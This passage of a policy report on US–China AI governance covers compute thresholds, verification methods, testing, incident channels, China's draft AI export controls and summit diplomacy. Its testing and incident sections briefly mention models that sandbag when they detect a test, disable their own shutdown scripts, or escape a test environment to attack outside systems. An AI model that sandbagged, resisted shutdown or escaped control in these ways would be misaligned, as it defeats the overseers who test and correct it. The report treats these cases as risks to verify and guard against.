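The speed limit would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The current American lead of about three months is longer than the first delay but shorter than the second. If these uncertain estimates are right and China can advance independently, the United States could eventually lose its lead by adopting even this fairly modest rule alone.

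Testing, incident reports and better security against theft take far less time, so the argument about losing the lead hardly applies to them. They would reduce the danger from American models whatever China did. The Institute for Progress recommends combining domestic measures with work on an international agreement. Under its proposal, the United States would use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance.

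## What an agreement could control and check

An AI safety agreement needs rules, an institution to enforce them and technical ways to check compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) makes this distinction and covers only the technical part, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Rival governments must also address those problems, because a check that works technically may reveal more information than either side will accept.

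The table covers four things that an agreement could bind.

| Subject of the rule | Example of a breach | Who could detect it | Secrets the check could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | A developer trains above an agreed size without declaring it | Inspectors with access to chips or data centres | The number of chips, the timing of projects and perhaps training methods |
| Model weights | A developer publishes weights that it had to keep private, or passes them on secretly | Anyone, if the weights are public; very few people otherwise | None for public weights; security arrangements for private ones |
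| Testing before release | A developer skips the test, hides a bad result or submits a weaker version of the model | Evaluators who can compare the tested model with the released one | An unreleased model and its dangerous abilities |
| Incident reports | A developer or government conceals a serious accident | Victims, other companies and employees | Security flaws and unannounced projects |

### The size of a training run

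Most research on verification concerns large training runs, because they need a lot of hardware, which is harder to hide than software. The usual proposal is a threshold for training compute. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), the EU's AI Act sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a US export rule, since rescinded, used a threshold of 10^26.

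Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but averages 40 percent of that speed because it spends part of its time waiting for data. It then completes about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, such as 29,000 chips working for 100 days. With 5,000 chips, the same run would take about 19 months.

A cluster of 29,000 chips is difficult to hide because it needs about 40 megawatts of power, assuming each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling. But some frontier models need far less hardware. On the same assumptions, training Grok 3 would have taken about 100,000 chips for 100 days, while Kimi K2 Thinking would have taken only about 1,200 for the same period. A treaty that applied only to training runs above 10^26 operations would therefore have missed Kimi K2 Thinking, the more capable of the two models.

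Lowering the threshold would catch more of the capable models, but also many that pose little danger. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time.

Raising the threshold creates a different problem, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and tests on one scale and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The next table applies that rate to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

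The last column assumes that a country has a million registered chips and that an inspector can tell from a chip's records whether it took part in a forbidden run. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part, an inspector who checks *n* at random misses all of them with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The column gives the *n* that reduces this probability to 5 percent.

| Time from now | Operations needed | Chips needed for 100 days | Chips to check for a 95% chance of detection |
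|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.0 × 10^26 | 29,000 | 100 |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 620 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 3,700 |

Inspectors could still manage 3,700 checks. The greater difficulty is that a government could keep 800 chips off the register, and sampling would never find them.

A compute threshold also doesn't account for how a developer obtained its data. A developer that distils a stronger model gets part of the benefit of that model's training without repeating the computation. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend updating thresholds as the technology changes and adding other measures. Training compute therefore makes more sense in an agreement as a reason to examine a developer closely than as the definition of a dangerous model.

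### Ways to check a training run

Three studies set out most of the methods under discussion. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) designed a system for large training runs that works in three stages:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, which an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about the training run to prove how it produced those weights.
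3. Governments monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody can collect a large number of untracked chips.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) compares ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A government can use satellites, energy data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers with little or no help from the country it suspects. It needs that country's consent to inspect data centres, chip factories or AI developers. Location tracking and automatic reporting by chips need rules about the hardware.

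*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposed six largely independent layers of verification, so that cheating would require defeating several at once. The layers combine security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Much of the technology did not yet exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

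The methods are at very different stages:

| Method | State of development in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Sales and customs records exist; audits of cloud capacity are new | Smuggled chips, and factories closed to inspectors |
| Data-centre inspection | Feasible now, except against the most determined deception | What the chips do between visits |
| Records of computation | Under development | Undeclared data centres |
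| Satellite and energy data | In use | Small sites, and the purpose of the computing |
| Whistleblowers | Possible now | Employees who fear prosecution |

#### Chip accounting

Accounting means keeping a register of who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Governments could practise this on American chip controls, which already depend on knowing where exported chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) makes this case and rates remote video inspections of data centres as relatively established. In one version, an auditor directs a live walk through the building to confirm that restricted chips are there. Auditing how much computing power a cloud company supplies to each customer is a newer idea. These methods are all relatively invasive, though a fixed video system is invasive mainly during setup.

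A register limited to the best-known AI labs would probably leave out most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of all AI compute. Cloud companies and other businesses own much of the rest, and a developer could rent it from them.

China's own chip industry makes the task harder. American officials can in principle trace American exports, but they have no sales records for chips that a Chinese factory sells to a Chinese customer. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on such chips. A complete register would therefore need inspectors in Chinese factories, where they would learn about production volumes and defects, which Beijing has good reason to keep from Washington.

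#### Data-centre inspection

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), periodic or surprise inspections of data centres are possible with existing technology. Inspectors would count chips, compare serial numbers with the register and examine the network connecting them. The main cost is labour, and inspectors cannot watch every site continuously.

The usual model for checking an agreement is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines accounts of nuclear material with site visits, remote surveillance, satellite images and environmental samples. Enriching uranium can leave traces that inspectors can find long afterwards, but a chip that trained a forbidden AI model looks the same as one that served a shopping website. Inspectors would therefore also need to know what the chips computed.

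A government that set out to deceive inspectors would be much harder to catch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues, who consider its highest level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

#### Records of computation

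Shavit's design has a weakness when used between rivals, because neither China nor the United States would trust the other to make the chip or device that keeps the records. An American device might spy on China, and a Chinese one might keep false records.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid this by recording traffic outside the chips. Equipment on the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world takes fingerprints of everything that passes. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data. It need not reveal the data, but it shows whether a record the developer later produces has been altered. Inspectors would still have to work out from those records whether the computing obeyed the rules.

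This method covers only data centres that a country has declared, so it would have to work alongside chip accounting or satellite data, which can point to undeclared sites.

#### Satellite and energy data

Intelligence agencies can photograph new data centres, cooling equipment and power lines without anyone's permission. Electricity use gives a rough idea of how many chips are running. Neither photographs nor electricity use can show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, so this evidence is better for choosing which sites to inspect than for proving a breach.

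Its value will fall as training becomes more efficient. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the 800 chips in the last row of the table would draw about one megawatt, which an ordinary factory or office complex could hide.

#### Whistleblowers

An employee can report things that satellites cannot detect, such as an order to split one training run into several smaller ones. Large projects involve many people, and more than 1,300 American laboratory employees have already signed a public letter about slowing down.

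Relying on employees to report secret projects is likely to work less well in China, where someone who told a foreign inspector about one could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. The Paris Call promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, but China did not sign it. An agreement would need to give employees in both countries legal protection for reporting to a joint body, though people might still doubt that the protection would hold.

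### Testing before release

A duty to test models would achieve little unless the agreement specified how to test them. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that tests usually limit how much computing an AI agent may use, and that raising the limit changes both how capable the agent appears and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. In March 2026 the institute found that modest limits understate models' ability in cyber tasks. A developer could therefore make a model look safe by stopping the test early. Rivals would have to agree on the computing limit as well as the test questions.

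Evaluators would also need to know that the tested model was the one on sale. A developer could submit a fingerprint of the weights at the time of the test, and evaluators could compare it with the version the company runs for customers. That requires access to the company's computers, but not a copy of the weights. The comparison would not expose a model that performs worse on purpose when it detects a test, which TC260 now includes among known risks.

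The test results are also sensitive. If a Chinese evaluator found that an American model could break into a power grid, the report might help the Chinese military. Each country could instead test its own developers' models with jointly agreed methods and tell the other only whether a model had passed. In China, the CAC already tests services before launch and could add questions about dangerous capabilities. But the United States would then have to take the CAC's word for the results, which verification is meant to avoid.

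Open-weight models are easier to check. Once the weights are public, the other government can repeat the tests without permission and see whether the developer reported the results honestly, although by then anyone else can download the model too.

A rule tied to release also comes too late for accidents during development, such as a model escaping from its test environment. To cover those, the agreement would have to require tests before a company uses a model internally, when outsiders are far less likely to notice a breach.

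### Incident reports

Reporting accidents takes developers little time, and governments need no new hardware to exchange the reports. The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents in September 2026. For a failure to report to count as a violation, an agreement would have to list the events that must be reported and set a deadline. For example, it might require a report within three days whenever a model enters a computer system without authorisation.

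Whether an incident is detected depends on whether it harms anyone outside the company. OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack on Hugging Face secret for long, because Hugging Face knew about it. If a model disables its own shutdown script inside a laboratory, no one outside is harmed, and the public might learn of it only from an employee.

Companies and governments have reasons to stay silent. A report may reveal an unannounced model or a security flaw that others could exploit, and the rival government may use the report for propaganda. Confidential reports would reduce these risks. But if only the two governments can read them, independent experts cannot tell whether either government is leaving things out.

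### Open weights

The release of model weights is the hardest thing for an agreement to control. A breach would be obvious, but inspectors could not reverse it, whereas they could halt an illegal training run.

An agreement would therefore have to apply before a developer publishes a model's weights. It could require evaluators to remove the model's safeguards before testing it, since criminals would use a version without them. It could also require a delay between selling access to the model and publishing its weights, so that defenders have time to repair the weaknesses the model finds. Moonshot left 12 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A 90-day minimum would be easy to check without exposing any secrets, because both dates are public.

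Rules restricting the publication of model weights would burden Chinese developers more than the leading American ones, which already keep their best weights private. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as limits on training or looser chip controls. A ban would also contradict China's calls for open-source sharing in its diplomatic texts.

Openness also has safety benefits. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, points out that testing a model takes far less computing than training one. With public weights, many more researchers can look for dangers and build safety tools. This is a good argument for publishing models of moderate ability, but it is weaker for a model that can find unknown flaws in common software, because researchers who discover the danger cannot withdraw copies that have already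 been released.

#### The Chinese debate before October 2026

Chinese officials began closed-door talks in June 2026 about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. MOFCOM led the talks, which involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

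FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a Washington research organisation, attributes the talks to growing concern about what Chinese models can do in cyberattacks. This concern conflicted with an open-source strategy that depends on easy foreign access to the models. Industry participants reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would slow innovation and reduce adoption abroad (TechRepublic, *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*). Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues in July that they felt no government pressure to close their models, but Graylin and colleagues thought the consensus for openness might be less durable than those leaders believed.

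### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部 [MOFCOM], 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The announcement also requires exporters to register transfers of these technologies while the ministries revise the catalogue.

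#### The draft controls

China's catalogue bans companies from exporting prohibited technologies and requires them to get a licence to export restricted ones. MOFCOM's spokesperson gave AI that generates and mutates malicious code as an example of a prohibited technology, and AI that helps find software vulnerabilities as an example of a restricted one.

Yuyuan Tantian lists three of the numerical thresholds: more than 10^26 operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and capability among the world's top ten. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the business publication Caixin, reports that models above 2 trillion parameters would face restrictions. On that reading, the draft covers Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion.

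Adding size and rank to compute sensibly addresses the weakness of a threshold based on compute alone. Anyone can count the parameters in a published file, although a developer could stop just short of 2 trillion. A top-ten rule would not need amending as the frontier advances, but it depends on whose ranking officials use and is hard to apply to a model that nobody outside the company has tested. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also emphasises the proposal's focus on the strongest systems.

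Other parts of the draft concern state security more than dangerous capabilities. Yuyuan Tantian explains that China would ban exports of any model, however small, trained on "core data", the most sensitive category of data under Chinese law. The draft would also control designs for AI chips and the fast connections between them.

The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it reaches foreigners:

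| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishing new weights | Automatic licence |
| Installing the model on computers abroad | Licence required |
| Installing it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Access through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Running a lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls |

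AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports the exemption for online access. The exemption makes some sense for safety because the company keeps the weights and can block a customer or switch the model off. A foreign criminal could still use the model until the company noticed.

The automatic licence for publication is harder to defend on safety grounds. MOFCOM's spokesperson said exporters could essentially proceed as soon as they had filed. A company would face a stricter procedure for installing a model on one foreign customer's computers than for publishing it worldwide. The spokesperson presented the automatic licence as support for open-source innovation and promised further help for exports needed in WAICO members' joint work.

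#### Registration and the end of the comment period

The registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement. A company must register before it does any of the following with a listed technology:

- transfers ownership to someone abroad
- licenses it for use abroad
- comes under the ownership or control of a foreign party
- makes any other transfer for which MOFCOM demands registration.

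The company states the recipient, destination, technology, intended use and expected price. It also decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. The form suits a sale to a known customer better than a public release, which has no particular recipient or destination.

Registration has not stopped open releases. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, published models and licensed technology abroad, according to Yuyuan Tantian. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

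The public comment period on the draft closed on 15 November. The new prohibitions and licences apply only once the ministries formally revise the catalogue and bring it into force, and the announcement set no date for that. Registration remains compulsory until then.

#### Whether Beijing could keep a promise about weights

The announcement would give Beijing most of the legal means to stop a Chinese developer from publishing dangerous weights. By offering a licence for publication, MOFCOM treats publication as an export it can regulate. If China promised not to release the weights of models above some level of capability, the ministry could withdraw the automatic licence for them or move them to the prohibited list without a new law. The spokesperson said the catalogue would change as technology develops.

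The promise would still have gaps:

- **Transfers from China.** The controls apply when restricted technology moves out of China. If a Chinese company trained a model in a foreign data centre and published it from there, MOFCOM might have no transfer to license.
- **Self-assessment.** Companies judge whether a model is covered, so an honest mistake or a convenient one could put the weights online before any official looked at them.
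- **General models.** Much depends on whether officials would treat a general model that can also find vulnerabilities, such as GLM-5.3, as a restricted hacking technology.
- **Theft.** Export law does little to stop foreign spies or criminals from stealing weights that a company has kept private.

Export controls also do not restrict what a developer may train or use inside China, so they could support a promise about weights but not one about training.

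The United States could check the result by watching download sites, without seeing MOFCOM's files, but it would learn of a failure only after the model was released. An agreement could require MOFCOM to notify the United States when a company applies to publish a model above the threshold, and to attach the test results. This would reveal the company's commercial plans a few weeks early, but that information is much less sensitive than what inspectors would see in a chip factory.

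## United States–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

By early December 2026, more than two years of talks between the United States and China had produced a statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a promise to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The talks had not produced any limits on AI that either government could violate.

Talks of this kind can lead to three sorts of result:

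- In a *dialogue*, officials exchange views and promise little more than to meet again.
- A *confidence-building measure* is a practical step, such as a hotline, that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. It does not limit what either may build.
- A *binding agreement* gives each government duties that it can break.

In 1963, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, which was a confidence-building measure, and signed a binding treaty against nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The two countries' results on AI are more modest:

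| Outcome | Class |
|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Dialogue |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Confidence-building measure, with no means of checking it |
| Regular AI talks, agreed in May 2026 | Dialogue |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Confidence-building measure, with its rules still unpublished |
| Planned military memorandum on crisis communication, September 2026 | Confidence-building measure, once concluded |
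| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | None yet, since nobody has said what they are |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Confidence-building measure at most, if China confirms it |

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and the meeting went badly.

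Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, blames Beijing in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He writes that the Americans sent technical experts to describe the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about American controls on chips. He concludes that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology.

A less sinister explanation, from MacCarthy and Schonander's (2026) Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, is that the delegations did not match, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Diplomats who handle the whole relationship with Washington would probably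 raise China's main complaint about that relationship.

The next rounds could help settle this if China sends AI specialists. If they also spend the time on chips, McGuire is probably right. If they discuss how to test models, the choice of delegates was a large part of the problem.

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again before the Beijing summit two years later. The Geneva channel and the State Department post that had helped run it ended with the change of American administration.

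In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In mid-2026 Asia Society still described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The statement covers the decision itself but not the steps leading up to it. An AI system could still analyse radar data, warn of an attack and recommend a response to a president with minutes to decide. Neither government can check what the other has installed. MacCarthy and Schonander add that neither government made its policy depend on the other's, so the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Both governments probably gave up little by making the statement, since neither is likely to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

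McGuire calls the statement sensible but thinks nuclear weapons are "likely a class of one". He sees no other military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up.

### Beijing, May 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point in the effort to restart talks. Donald Trump, Biden's successor, visited Beijing five weeks later, from 13 to 15 May.

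China's foreign ministry said the Chinese and US presidents had a "constructive exchange" on AI and would establish an intergovernmental dialogue. The ministry gave no agenda, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks. Asia Society noted that Washington had issued no formal statement to match Beijing's.

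Bessent's aim would be hard to reconcile with the Chinese practice of publishing strong open-weight models. If China had agreed to it, that would have been a real concession, but the foreign ministry's announcement did not mention the aim.

The two countries discussed AI under their trade consultation mechanism 18 weeks after the summit. Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on 20 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The official account mentions AI in one sentence, after tariffs and other trade business. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry confirmed this was the mechanism's first AI dialogue.

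This was an odd setting for safety talks because the participants negotiate tariffs and could easily start exchanging safety commitments for economic ones. American supporters of the dialogue have mostly warned against such exchanges.

### Washington, September 2026

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Trump posted beforehand that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI was "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

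Despite that difference, this summit left the clearest written record. The seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House published almost the same paragraph, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American version schedules the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November, and uses "super intelligence", or "SI", where the Chinese version uses "AI".

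Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for all AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless as long as both sides mean the same technology, but a channel for "super intelligence" incidents, if read literally, might not cover an accident with an ordinary model.

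Foreign Minister Wang Yi later said the leaders had also agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). That promise is not among the eight items. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

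On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the November round of the dialogue had not yet taken place.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen (Michelle Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

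Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls these "minimum guardrails" and adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence but not its definition. Trump had resisted guardrails in September, so the agreement was at least a change of tone. China's account repeated Xi's September statement that AI should stay "always under human control".

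The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a major operation without a human involved.

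The first of these rules would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while the last would allow it if a person had launched the operation. "Involved" is also a weak word, since it would cover an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds. The weakest version would constrain either army very little, so agreeing to it would not disprove McGuire's prediction that nuclear weapons are a special case.

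Neither side has explained how the understanding on human control of military AI would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned it (November 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The evidence for it is therefore what one American official said in an interview.

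The table compares the two governments' accounts of the three summits.

| Summit | Both confirm | Only the American side reports | Only the Chinese side reports | In writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Officials will hold talks on AI | The aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors; a start within four to eight weeks | A "constructive exchange" between the presidents | A Chinese announcement of the dialogue |
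| Washington | A dialogue on risks and benefits; another exchange by the end of November; an incident channel | Agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | Agreement to prevent misuse and abuse of AI together | Matching paragraphs from both governments |
| Shenzhen | The presidents discussed AI | Agreement on "joint guardrails"; human involvement in military decisions | Keeping AI "always under human control" | Nothing on military decisions |

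Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies.

### The incident channel

The channel is the most useful result so far because it addresses a danger that neither government can deal with alone. If AI agents escaped from a test at a Chinese laboratory and broke into an American power company, much as GPT-6.0 broke into Hugging Face, American officials would see an attack coming from China and might retaliate. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, warned before the Beijing summit that others could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack.

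A quick call from Beijing could prevent that, particularly if it included technical details that helped the company shut the agents out. American officials could check those details rather than take the explanation on trust.

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but few details are public. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it for and what each side would tell the other. Neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

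A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The planned memorandum between the two militaries could make such refusals less likely, but it is separate from the AI channel.

### Safety in parallel

American experts disagree about what the talks should try to achieve. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer whatever the other does. The argument in Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, runs as follows:

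1. Binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now, because both countries think AI will decide which of them leads.
2. Each government still has selfish reasons to prevent disasters, so the most important decisions will be domestic.
3. Officials can help each other carry out those decisions by sharing new threats and ways to test for them.
4. They should share only methods that improve safety much more than capability. Sheehan's example is a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, which Americans should want even an adversary to adopt.
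5. Regular talks also show each side what the other is doing. Without that information, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win the race.

The plan does not require the two sides to trust each other. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, Americans cannot simply believe them, but by asking detailed questions they can soon learn whether the officials have thought about it. Each side would gain confidence in the other's understanding of the risk, but not in its intentions.

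Sheehan thinks the United States and China could learn from each other. American researchers have more experience testing for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese regulators know how to run a large registration and testing system. American officials could learn from those procedures even though Chinese regulators test mainly for unlawful content.

The plan would not produce a long slowdown, because no government would hold its developers back for a year on the basis of productive talks alone. Sheehan accepts that the plan may not be enough and treats binding agreements as a bonus.

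### Narrow talks under maximum pressure

McGuire also wants talks confined to safety, but expects them to achieve nothing until the United States is much further ahead. He thinks Beijing worries more about falling behind than about terrorists with dangerous models. Beijing has long refused serious arms control with Washington, and its leaders never went through a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, which persuaded American and Soviet leaders to negotiate.

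McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude. Washington could loosen its export controls and hope for good faith, wait for an AI disaster, or tighten the controls until China fears American AI enough to want limits on it. He prefers tightening the controls. Before the Beijing summit, he estimated the American lead at eight months and thought much stricter controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months, since Chinese companies depend heavily on American computing power. He expected China to produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms.

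Cold War history gives this argument mixed support. The 1963 test ban came when the United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons. But the superpowers did not limit their missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A country that is far behind may refuse any limit that would keep it behind.

McGuire's claims about cheating are also in tension. He says an agreement made now would be impossible to verify, yet he expects China to obey a later one because it would fear that superior American models could detect violations. Nobody has shown that a better AI model could find a secret training run.

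Trump and Xi held their November summit three days after Washington tightened the chip rules, so US pressure need not end the talks. But the summit is not evidence that pressure made China more willing to accept limits, because the only Chinese wording from Shenzhen repeats what Xi had said two months earlier.

### Technical exchange without negotiation

MacCarthy and Schonander take Sheehan's idea and turn it into an agenda. Specialists from government agencies would meet often to compare how they test models for three kinds of risk:

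- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons
- errors that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure such as power grids.

The two governments would also share ways to reduce these risks, but they would not trade concessions. Both would send senior officials together with technical experts, to avoid repeating the mismatch in Geneva.

Others want the dialogue to do more. Paul Triolo, the industry analyst who reported from the Shanghai AI conference, has suggested that it could define "red lines" for AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity, military escalation and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think this goes too far for the next stage of talks, though red lines might follow once the two sides have built some trust.

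In July, MacCarthy and Schonander proposed keeping export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They would let experts discuss how to make open-weight models more secure, but would not press China to stop publishing them, because Beijing would see that as an attack on its industry. This makes the talks easier to hold but postpones the hardest problem. China has since proposed its own export controls on the most capable models, so the subject may now be less provocative than MacCarthy and Schonander feared.

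The dialogue as Bessent described it in November, with an exchange of testing methods, is closest to this approach. It differs mainly in that the talks began in a trade negotiation.

### Chinese experts' terms

Several Chinese scholars set out their own conditions around the time of the Beijing summit. They do not speak for the government, but they help shape the debate in China. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises their views.

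Xiao Qian has the most limited aims. She calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommends narrow cooperation on risks the two countries clearly share. Besides a channel for incidents, she suggests technical exchanges on safety tests, joint exercises to rehearse an AI crisis, and talks about terminology. Talks about terminology could be valuable because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security".

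Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, to join the nuclear statement. He also wants China and the United States to add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, so the two governments would have to agree on red lines for its use. Their agreement would then begin to cover the systems that inform the final decision, as well as the decision itself.

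Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets three conditions:

- **Reciprocity.** Both sides would share incident reports and testing methods. China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone.
- **Limited scope.** Talks would cover high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command. Neither side should use AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.
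- **Openness.** Developing countries must have a part in global AI governance.

Much of this fits what Sheehan and the Brookings commentators want. All of them favour exchanging test methods, and none proposes a binding treaty as the first step. McGuire's plan is harder to reconcile with Cai's conditions because it calls for deliberately widening the gap between the two sides before asking China to negotiate.

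### Chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" bargain, the United States would loosen its export controls and China would accept limits or checks on its AI. Opponents of this idea are easier to find than people who have formally proposed it.

Chinese officials want looser controls. They raised the subject in Geneva, and McGuire reports that Chinese companies and leaders repeatedly call the controls the biggest constraint on their AI. But the published accounts of the talks mention no safety commitment that Beijing has offered in return, and Xiao, Sun and Cai did not make chips a condition of cooperation.

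There is still a reasonable case for trading chips for verification. Accepting strict verification would be a major concession for China, and chips are among the few things Washington could offer in return. The two governments could proceed in stages, with each chip delivery following a successful inspection.

The American critics all oppose such a bargain, though they disagree about much else. McGuire objects that it would help China catch up and leave the United States hoping that China would keep its word. Sheehan thinks a government that works on safety only as a concession will do the work badly, and says American officials should walk away if a bargain is all China wants. MacCarthy and Schonander fear that a bargain would turn a technical exchange into a negotiation.

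Exchanging chips for safety promises would also be difficult to carry out, because China could withdraw a promise in a day and the United States could not take back chips already installed in Chinese data centres. Making the exchange in stages would reduce this problem but not remove it.

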